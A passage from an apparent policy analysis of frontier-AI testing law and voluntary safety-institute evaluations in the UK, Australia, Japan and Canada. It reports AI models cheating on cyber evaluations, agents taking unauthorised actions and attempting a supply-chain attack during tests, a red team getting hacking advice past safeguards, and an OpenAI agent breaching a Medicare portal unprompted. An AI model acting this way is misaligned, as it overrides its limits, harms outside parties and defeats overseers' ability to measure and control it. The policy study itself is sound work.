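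The commission described a case where general rules are not enough. Australia requires imported car models to meet design rules before anyone can drive them on its roads, because the government decided that technology-neutral law could not deal adequately with defective vehicles. Frontier models are also imports whose defects a buyer cannot easily see. The comparison is imperfect, since engineers know far more about testing brakes than evaluators know about testing models for dangerous capabilities. Still, it suggests that a frontier testing duty could meet the commission's own standard for last-resort regulation.

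The commission did not examine that possibility in any depth. It listed biological and chemical attacks and loss of control among the risks that other experts had identified, then argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Its detailed examples came from medical products, consumer law and deepfakes. This focus is not surprising, since Chalmers had asked it about productivity, but it limits how far ministers could rely on the report in decisions about frontier models.

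Among those who gave evidence, business groups generally wanted to delay mandatory rules, while unions, children's charities and AI safety groups generally did not. The Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, proposed as a compromise that the government do a quick gap analysis while continuing to work on the guardrails. The commission replied that the government could not design the guardrails properly until it knew what the gaps were.

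This is the best evidence from any of the four countries that a government decided on the merits. An independent body published its reasons four months before the government decided, and the government then did roughly what the body had recommended. But the decision was about a law covering every high-risk use of AI in the economy, rather than frontier testing duties alone.

### The case for a middle power to wait

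A government could combine these documents into an argument against binding tests without mentioning the United States. A test costs a developer about the same whether it opens a market of 27 million people or one of 340 million, so a demanding local test is more likely to delay or prevent a release in a small country. Investors who dislike a country's rules, or can't predict them, can also build elsewhere.

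Another reason for caution is that evaluators still disagree about what a test result proves, and a parliament might write a method into law that is obsolete two years later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes this concern as part of Japan's philosophy of "agile governance", which holds that rigid rules soon go out of date in fast-moving fields. Existing laws also apply to most of what people do with AI. A country that waits can copy what works elsewhere, and its citizens still gain some protection from tests that larger countries require.

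Each of these points is stronger against a broad or unusual law than against a narrow one that follows other countries' practice, though someone who accepts them all can still reject a testing duty on principle. If a developer has already assessed a model for South Korea or the European Union, it can send the same results to Australia for little more than the cost of the paperwork. Parliament can also put the duty in law and leave the methods to guidelines, as South Korea did. That makes the tests easier to update but gives officials more discretion.

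The Productivity Commission wanted Australia to be a "regulation taker" that follows international standards, but found no consensus to follow. It found that among the 38 OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, those with no AI-specific law accounted for 49 per cent of the group's GDP, those with a broad law for 35 per cent, and those with a narrow one for 16 per cent.

The count is a poor guide to frontier testing. It lists the United States state by state and puts California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act among the narrow laws, although the act covers the developers a testing duty would target, many of which have their headquarters in the state. It also lists the UK as having a bill before parliament, but this was a private member's bill from the House of Lords, not the one the government had promised. By December 2025 there was more agreement about frontier developers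 than about AI in general, but still little about compulsory testing.

### Investment was low before anyone proposed a testing law

Japan attracted little private AI investment even without strict AI rules. In 2023 it relied on voluntary guidelines and had no general AI law, and by the Cabinet Office's figures it received about a hundredth of the private AI investment that went to the United States. The UK, which also had no AI law that year, attracted more than five times as much as Japan despite having a smaller economy, so something other than AI regulation must explain most of the difference between them.

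In December 2025, the Japanese government admitted in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) that Japan trailed even some smaller economies in investment and that the lag was growing every year. It blamed slow adoption, among other things, and said that people did not understand AI's effects and risks well enough. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), published in July 2026, reports that the gap with other growing countries had widened by 2025. The AI Promotion Act took effect only in June 2025, so it is too soon to call the act a failure, but the years of soft law before it had not closed the gap either.

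Similarly, Australia's Productivity Commission found that the country's businesses were slower to adopt AI than those abroad and that investment was comparatively low. It was unsure how strongly this was related to policy, and suggested that Australia's generally low rate of business investment might partly explain it.

The absence of a testing duty was therefore not enough to bring the investment these governments wanted. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar point about Japan, noting that data, computing power, skilled workers and the general ease of doing business also matter. A testing law could still have done harm, and a country that already struggles to attract investors might be especially reluctant to give them another reason to stay away.

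### What studies of European privacy law found

The Productivity Commission's main evidence that regulation can reduce innovation came from the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. It summarised studies that found large effects:

- **Investment:** technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States.
- **Data:** European firms reduced the amount of data they stored by 26 per cent relative to American firms.
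- **Profits:** the profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points.
- **New products:** the number of new apps entering the global market fell by half.
- **Compliance:** in one survey, firms with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million on the transition.

Comparing Europe with the United States helps to separate the law's effects from worldwide changes in the technology industry. But many American firms also had to follow the GDPR, so the law's true effect could be larger than the comparison suggests. The commission noted that most of the studies cover only the first few years, and that the effects may have faded as firms adapted. It also noted that some of the measured effects may reflect growing market concentration, though it did not think this could explain the overall results.

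The GDPR studies are a good reason to be careful with broad digital regulation. They are much weaker evidence about frontier testing duties, because the GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including makers of small apps. Smaller firms bore a proportionally heavier burden, which probably explains part of the fall in new products. A testing duty with a compute threshold would exempt such firms.

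| | Broad law on high-risk AI | Testing duty on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pays directly** | Many organisations that develop or use AI | A few very large developers |
| **Small firms** | Proportionally heavier costs | No direct costs, but possibly later access to new models |
| **Overlap with existing law** | Considerable in fields such as medical devices | Little before a model's release |
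| **Main costs** | Assessments and records across the economy | Testing, delay, and the risk of exposing trade secrets |
| **Relevance of the GDPR studies** | Fairly high | Low |

A legal duty to test would add the risk of penalties and, if a regulator has to see the results before release, the risk of delay. These risks would probably worry frontier developers more than the cost of the tests, since developers that signed the Seoul commitments should be paying for much of the work anyway.

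Delaying a model's release can be expensive. A developer with Anthropic's revenue earns about $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 5 per cent, each week of delay worldwide would cost the developer roughly $60 million. A small country would have little bargaining power to hold up a global release, because the developer could release the model everywhere else first. But a testing duty could be written to limit the delay, either by setting the regulator a short deadline or by requiring the test results without requiring approval, as South Korea's law does.

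### The cost of not deciding

Uncertainty about future rules can also put investors off. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Productivity Commission that unfinished legislation was creating a "wait-and-see" effect and dampening investment. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. The healthcare company Montu worried about excessive regulation but said the absence of clear rules "creates risks of its own".

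These companies are describing their own interests, and none measured the effect. But the complaint is plausible, and the commission accepted it as a reason not to introduce a sweeping new law. It is an equally good reason not to announce a law and leave it unpublished. Australian companies waited about 15 months to learn that the government had dropped the guardrails. Two years after Kyle's promise, developers in Britain still had no law and no clear statement that the government had abandoned it.

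A government that put growth first should have either published a narrow bill or ruled one out. Australia eventually ruled one out. Britain's delay is harder to explain as economic policy. It seems more likely that the government was avoiding a decision, perhaps because ministers were divided, it had other priorities, or it worried about the American reaction.

### Large figures that measure something else

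Both sides of the debate heard a lot about how much AI could add to the economy. Clifford's plan put the potential gain for the UK at £400 billion by 2030. The Productivity Commission thought AI would probably raise Australian labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty. Microsoft, which sells AI services, estimated that slow adoption could cost Britain more than £150 billion.

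These are estimates of what countries gain by using AI, or lose by using it slowly. They can't be used to estimate what a testing duty would cost without evidence of how much the duty would slow adoption.

If Australia's 4.3 per cent gain in labour productivity arrived evenly over ten years, and a testing duty delayed all of it by a month, productivity at any moment would be roughly 0.04 per cent lower than otherwise. That is still a significant sum in a large economy, but it is an overestimate, because businesses would keep using the previous models while they waited, and most take far longer than a month to adopt a new one. According to the commission's own evidence, only a third of Australian firms with fewer than five employees had adopted AI by early 2025, compared with 82 per cent of those with 200 to 500, and the small firms were not being held back by a short wait for the newest model.

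### Data centres and the threat to build elsewhere

Governments were also competing for data centres. A company can choose where to build one, but whether it can avoid a testing duty that way depends on what triggers the duty. Canada's amended bill would have covered foreign developers that served the local market, as South Korea's law does. Under such rules, a developer that serves the country's customers has the same duties wherever it builds its data centres.

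Copyright is different because developers can avoid Australia's rule by training overseas. The Productivity Commission explained that Australian law requires developers to obtain a licence before training on protected work, but only if the training takes place in Australia, and most developers train elsewhere. Fear of losing AI investment therefore gave ministers the most reason to give way on copyright. They still refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption, which suggests that this fear did not decide Australian policy. The commission also advised against changing copyright law for the time being, partly because markets for licences were still developing.

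Governments' offers to investors suggest that they saw other obstacles as more pressing. Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning approval and clean power. Australia's National AI Plan offered help with approvals to projects that met sustainability targets. These measures deal with land, electricity and permits, which a data centre needs whether or not the law requires developers to test their models.

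A developer could still hint that it will cancel a promised data centre if the government passes a law it dislikes. If the government held back as a result, that would be regulatory chill. The economic argument for dropping a testing duty then depends on how credible the threat is. A company that has found cheap power and a suitable site would lose both by cancelling.

### What the public wanted

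Voters did not push these governments away from regulation. The Cabinet Office's outline of the Japanese bill cited a 2023 survey by the consulting firm KPMG, in which 77 per cent of people in Japan thought AI needed regulation, compared with 67 per cent in the United States, 65 per cent in Germany and 56 per cent in China. Only 13 per cent in Japan thought that current rules and laws made AI safe to use, compared with 74 per cent in China. The Productivity Commission cited a Stanford University index that ranked Australians and Britons among the least optimistic nationalities about AI.

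The Cabinet Office used these results to argue that Japan needed a law, but proposed one without penalties. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because someone who agrees that AI needs regulation may be thinking of fake videos, stolen artwork or lost jobs, and may never have heard of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The question also leaves out any drawbacks of regulation. Support might fall if people had to choose between a strict law and earlier access to a useful product, or hold up if they knew the law applied to only a few foreign companies.

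Polls like this also don't measure how much people care. A voter can favour AI regulation and still choose a party for its policies on housing or tax, so ministers can drop an AI bill with little risk of losing votes. In Japan, where 9 per cent of people used generative AI, many respondents were presumably judging a technology they had not tried. Their answers still make it hard for the government to claim that it left out penalties because the public wanted light regulation.

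## What voluntary testing by safety institutes delivered

Ministers who dropped or delayed a testing law relied on safety institutes to test frontier models with the developers' consent. The institutes' record therefore helps show why governments chose voluntary testing, as well as what it did for safety, because a government that thought voluntary testing was the better policy had good reason to fund it properly and to act when it failed.

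### Five institutes with unequal resources

The British institute is by far the largest of the five. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. The institute also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, puts the government's total backing at £360 million. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about US$10 million in 2026.

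Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. Even if Australia spent its institute's whole A$29.9 million in one year, it would spend only about a quarter as much as the UK spends on its institute annually.

| Institute | Opened | Legal position | Work on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | November 2023 | Part of the Cabinet Office, with no regulatory powers | Tests models before and after release, and publishes some results |
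| **Japan** | February 2024 | No power to compel developers | Evaluates frontier models |
| **Canada** | November 2024 | No power to compel developers | Works with other institutes on evaluation methods |
| **South Korea** | November 2024 | Named in the AI Basic Act, which does not clearly let it evaluate deployed systems | Analyses risks and develops evaluation standards |
| **Australia** | 2026 | No power to compel developers | Shares methods and findings with the UK |

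Japan's government has promised to expand its institute, according to Haggard and McKinney. They also point out that researchers have built nearly all evaluation methods in English. The Japanese and South Korean institutes could therefore check how models behave in Japanese and Korean, which the British institute is less suited to do.

The institutes cooperate closely on methods. Since December 2025 the UK has coordinated an international network that includes Canada, Australia and the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In May 2026 British and Australian ministers signed an agreement for their institutes to share research findings and good practice, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*.

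Shared methods help a small institute test well, but it also needs access to the models. When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The Star reports. Canada, Australia and Japan had to rely on what the British institute published or passed on.

The UK's spending is good evidence that it took voluntary testing seriously. Canada and Australia spent less, so the evidence for them is weaker, although a small country may sensibly leave the most expensive tests to an ally.

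British ministers showed less interest in giving the institute legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get any, the minister Feryal Clark did not promise them and replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026, another MP asked about compulsory independent assessments, and Kanishka Narayan answered that the institute's role was to build evidence of the risks and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute also did not gain the independence from ministers that Peter Kyle had promised. The government's *AI Security Institute* page lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

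### How a voluntary British evaluation works

A typical evaluation has six stages:

1. **Agreement:** the developer and the institute settle terms. For example, the institute signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*.
2. **Access:** the developer lets the institute use the model, usually before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given what the institute calls deep system access for work on safeguards, as Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, explains.
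3. **Tests:** the institute measures what the model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its red team also tries to get round the model's safeguards.
4. **Feedback:** the institute tells the developer what it found. The developer tries to fix the problems and reports back.
5. **Publication:** the institute publishes some results and shares others only with certain companies and government agencies.
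6. **Release:** the developer decides whether to release the model, when, and to whom.

The feedback has probably made some models safer. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times that developers strengthen their systems in response to its work. But the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026 the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. These results show the testers' skill, but also that skilled outsiders could still break developers' safeguards.

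The public cannot check how many of those gaps developers have closed, because the institute keeps much of its research private. It has good reason to, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. A regulator would also have to keep some findings secret, but it could order a company to fix a fault and check that it had.

It is also unclear how much developers reveal. The institute claims on its page to have privileged access to their "development approaches", but the New York Times reports that researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both statements could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training data. Even then, a tester who knows nothing about a model's training cannot easily tell whether the developer prepared it for a particular test.

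### The Mythos Preview test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a UK minister later told the House of Lords that the British institute had received the model beforehand. The institute published its cyber results six days after the announcement.

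The most demanding test that Mythos Preview completed was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. It gave the model ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the long simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at shorter expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The long simulation is more informative than the exercises because real attackers have to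 combine many skills over a long period.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so by a standard statistical calculation, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even a 7 per cent rate would worry a company's security staff, because an attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts would give a roughly even chance of at least one success.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no human defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

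Other limits of the tests may have understated the model's ability. The model was still improving when it reached its token budget, so a larger budget would probably have produced better results. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck on ordinary office systems before it reached that equipment. The failure is poor evidence that industrial sites were safe from it.

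In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack could be chance, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before. A law that required only one assessment before release could have missed this improvement, unless it treated the newer version as a new model.

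The British government used the April findings to warn businesses, in *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any other model the institute had assessed. It also gave the institute's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. Companies could act on the warning even if they never used the model. But Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview, and the institute could not have imposed that restriction.

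### Short tests and faulty ones

Voluntary access to a model doesn't guarantee enough time to test it, because an institute can ask for more time but can't require it. At a Commons hearing in July 2026, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period had been compressed. The transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute had not evaluated the models. He called the evaluations "pretty full" and offered the committee more details, but he did not say whether the testing time had been cut short.

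The test methods also have problems. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the right answer can look more capable than it is. The institute also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. Compulsory tests would have the same problems, so these problems are better arguments for keeping test methods flexible than for making tests voluntary.

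In a more serious failure, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations. One of the models involved, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened its security. Developers and the US government now had a legitimate reason to ask how safely a foreign institute handles their models. The incident would also be a reason to include security standards for testers in any testing law.

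Parliament had trouble questioning the institute about its work. Liam Byrne, who chaired the committee that held the July hearing, complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This was probably poor administration, but if the government was going to rely on an institute without a law, MPs needed to be able to ask it whether the arrangement worked.

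### The dispute over access in September 2026

Byrne said at the July hearing that the United States had recently delayed British access to particular models. Narayan called the UK's ability to test models "very tenuous", though he was arguing for preserving the voluntary system. But in August he said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, IBTimes UK reported.

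On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, and the British institute was not among them. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne's committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office also pointed to Astra when journalists asked about Anthropic, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

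On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

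A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This makes the request more credible, but the official was anonymous, and neither the White House nor the companies confirmed it publicly.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office | Confirmed by the UK |
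| Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 at its launch | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter | Confirmed by both sides |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | Politico's two sources and an anonymous British official | Credibly reported |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | The order of events | Plausible, but not confirmed |
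| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan's statement | Confirmed by the UK |
| The institute regained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models | Narayan's general assurance | Not confirmed |

Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which recounts the Politico story in detail. This suggests that the decision was not Anthropic's alone, but it does not establish that the company had received an order.

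The institute had received Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which is hard to reconcile with the US official's description of the policy. Either American officials had reviewed those models quickly enough for British testing to go ahead, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as a resumption of testing after an American block on testers outside the United States, but the evidence does not establish that. The White House's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not prove that the request had ended. The Indian Express noted that the minister did not list every model under test, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

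Narayan said that a country like Britain, which depends on someone else's technology, has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that, after talks with the United States, the institute would be able to test the latest models.

### Companies that did not cooperate with Japan

Companies' lack of cooperation is better documented in Japan. A Cabinet Office working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act wrote in a draft outline on 18 November 2026 that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, the act's investigation power, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), a Japanese news report.

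The outline did not name the companies or say which inquiries they had ignored, so readers cannot tell whether they were frontier developers or smaller businesses, or whether they refused outright or just failed to answer. The outline also did not say that anyone had refused to let Japan's safety institute test a model. The working group had a reason to mention the ignored inquiries, since it was proposing new duties backed by penalties.

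This is still an official finding that soft law had failed to produce information the state asked for. The companies stayed anonymous, so they did not even suffer bad publicity.

### What voluntary access did well

The strongest argument for the voluntary system is that it started quickly. In February 2024, three months after it opened, the British institute announced that it had begun testing models before their release. If the UK had waited for Kyle's law, its government might not have tested either GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview before release.

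The institute also recruited people a conventional regulator might have struggled to attract. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, some of whom gave up pay worth millions. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000. They can change a test as soon as it becomes too easy. After Mythos Preview completed the network attack, the institute planned new simulations with active defences.

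The institute does not seem to have kept developers' goodwill by avoiding criticism. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also gave ministers blunt advice. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Andy Burnham read MPs a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

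At the July hearing, Narayan argued that the UK had won its access through expertise, and that any new approach should be shown to work better before it was adopted. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used the law to obtain models before release. That is a weak argument against trying to do so, because few countries had passed a law that could have compelled such access. Even South Korea's law does not require outside testing.

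His argument also makes it harder to tell whether ministers chose not to legislate or were deterred from doing so. They might have expected a law to produce worse tests, or they might have feared that developers would respond to one by withdrawing access. Narayan mentioned no threat to withdraw access, but he described British access as tenuous, which would be consistent with either explanation.

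### The missing right of access and power over release

The events of September showed that a developer can lawfully refuse a test without needing a reason, which is the main weakness of the voluntary system. In November a Commons committee listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

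The institute also has no power over what happens after a bad result. When Maynard asked whether the UK could stop a model's release, Narayan answered, "We cannot stop those models", and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. The institute's research partly supports him. The institute found that two recent models whose parameters anyone can download were only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Blocking a closed model may therefore gain a country only a few months, though that is enough time for software companies to repair many of the flaws that such a model would find.

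In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared AI with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. He said early laws to protect child workers had achieved little until Britain appointed factory inspectors in 1833. This is a fair argument for building an expert institute, but the inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills.

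By the end of November the government was still asking for cooperation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and independent evaluations of their models to AI companies.

### Whether a national law could secure access

A British testing law would apply to American developers that wanted British customers, and Parliament could require them to give the institute access as a condition of sale. How well that would work depends on what form American opposition takes.

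If the White House makes an informal request, as Politico reported, a developer with no legal duty in the UK has little reason to refuse its own government. If British law required a test, the developer could reply that it had to comply to sell the model there. The law would strengthen the developer's position as well as the institute's.

A formal American export ban would be much harder to overcome. The developer could not obey both governments, and it would probably obey the American one, which could prosecute its executives and restrict its whole business. The UK could fine the developer's British subsidiary or keep the model off the British market, but neither would give the institute access to the model, and a market ban would deny British businesses a product that their competitors could use.

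A British law that applied to models on sale in the UK would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had given it only to American organisations. A model can still threaten British computers if someone steals or misuses it abroad. Parliament could extend the testing duty to any developer with British customers, including for models it does not sell in the UK. That would give the UK a legal claim to have models like Mythos 5.1 tested, but it would make a direct conflict with US law more likely.

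A national law could therefore work better against a reluctant developer than against a determined foreign government. The UK would need the US government's agreement to obtain models that the US wants to keep at home. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 that included sharing access to models, but the UK still did not receive Mythos 5.1 at its launch.

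## The turn back toward binding duties in late 2026

In November 2026 the governments of Australia and Japan announced that they would legislate safety duties for frontier developers. Neither plan revived an earlier draft, and only Australia's clearly included testing. In Britain and Canada, where parliament or the press had reported similar dangers, the governments worked mainly towards international agreements.

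### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public medical spending in Australia at the time. It opened public and non-public files, and the incident also affected other federal and state data collections, according to the technology news site iTnews. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the direct consequences as minor.

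The delay in telling the government caused at least as much anger as the breach. OpenAI said it learned what had happened only in August, and it notified the government in September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report, says OpenAI sent the notice to a low-level public email inbox. It also says Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the government formally heard of the breach.

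It is unclear whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics says the agent did not, but the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry only that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. Both said they would welcome a law requiring companies to report them.

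A reporting law would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the breach within three days of discovering it, the government would have known in August, but not in June or July. Earlier detection depends on how closely a developer monitors its agents. An ordinary dangerous-capability evaluation might not have prevented the breach either, because it tests whether a model can break into a system when asked. This agent had been doing research, so the evaluators would also have had to test whether it would break in without being asked.

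### Australia's plan for frontier developers

Albanese's government had decided to legislate on AI before it knew about the breach. On 15 July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced Australian Standards for AI in the media release *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). The standards were to build on the expectations for data centres that the government had published in March. According to Computer Weekly, those expectations included paying for new power supplies and using water efficiently.

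Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) calls the prime minister's July speech a significant shift. The law firm lists copyright, national security, consumer protection, deepfakes and cyber security among the areas where the government might change the law. The July announcement therefore shows that the government had become more willing to legislate on AI, but specific duties for frontier developers came later.

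Ministers set out those duties on 10 November. In the joint statement that iTnews quotes, they said the protections would apply to all frontier AI companies that wanted to operate in Australia. The companies would have to:

- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
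- rapidly disclose incidents in which a model behaves in ways it should not.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age.

If parliament passes the plan in this form, Australia will have a binding testing duty, step five on the scale of legal force. The plan is narrower than the mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024 because it applies to frontier companies, not everyone who uses AI in a high-risk setting. It is also firmer on testing, since the earlier proposal left open whether developers could assess themselves.

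In the statement, ministers did not define a frontier company or give the size of the penalties. They also did not say whether a model would have to be evaluated before its release, or whether the regulator could stop the release after a bad result. However, the duty to maintain security controls would apply during development, so the law might cover some of the time before a model goes on sale, a period that Canada's failed bill largely ignored.

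The institute would also need many more skilled staff. It opened only in 2026, and its A$29.9 million would not cover much of the work if it had to evaluate every new frontier model. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the technology professionals were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job. Her organisation represents those professionals, so it has an interest in demanding more of them. But the question is fair, because evaluators who lack time or expertise could find little even when a company meets its duty to allow evaluation.

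Ministers also raised the possibility of criminal penalties. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that did something harmful and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This could give developers a reason to test even where no rule requires a particular test, since a developer that had never checked for a known danger would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably. The government agreed only to consider the offence, although some news reports presented it as settled.

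Companies that report incidents promptly would probably receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. Under any reporting law, companies may avoid looking for incidents if each one they find exposes them to a fine, and this protection could reduce that problem. The government expected to publish details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce the bill in 2027.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented regulation as compatible with investment. In a speech, he said he was serious about attracting frontier AI companies, and argued that AI's need for land, energy and computing power allowed Australia to "set the terms". According to Computer Weekly, he claimed that clearer rules and faster approvals would make the country more appealing to international investors.

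This argument is stronger for data centres than for model testing, because a developer can serve Australian customers from abroad. The government also hoped that more companies would train models in Australia, which it believed would give it more access to and influence over them. That could help with testing only if companies came.

### Japan's review, from October to the outline of 27 November

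Japan's ruling party was trying to strengthen voluntary testing less than a year before the government proposed new legal duties. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal of 19 December by a Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee, called for developers around the world to commission Japan's safety institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. It used the British institute as its benchmark and recommended cooperation agreements with leading developers, but developers would still have been free to refuse.

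The AI Promotion Act provided for its own review, which Japan's government formally began on 28 October 2026 with the first meeting of a Cabinet Office working group of seven academics, lawyers and business representatives. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, members identified a weakness in Article 16, the state's investigation power. Article 16 covers cases where someone's rights have already suffered, so it was doubtful whether officials could use it to demand a report when they only feared harm. One member also said that the laws for particular industries mostly deal with how people use AI and leave model development and experiments unregulated.

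Other members were wary of a broad law. They said companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the rules applied to them, and that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese businesses. Officials responded at the second meeting, on 11 November, by separating more capable systems from less capable ones, and specified serious risks from all others. They saw a strong need for new binding law only where a highly capable system posed one of the specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other cases.

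The working group heard from six companies that day. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, saying voluntary efforts were not enough. Google asked the government to avoid duties that companies would have to meet before providing an AI service. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to work the same way for foreign companies, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

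#### Who would be covered

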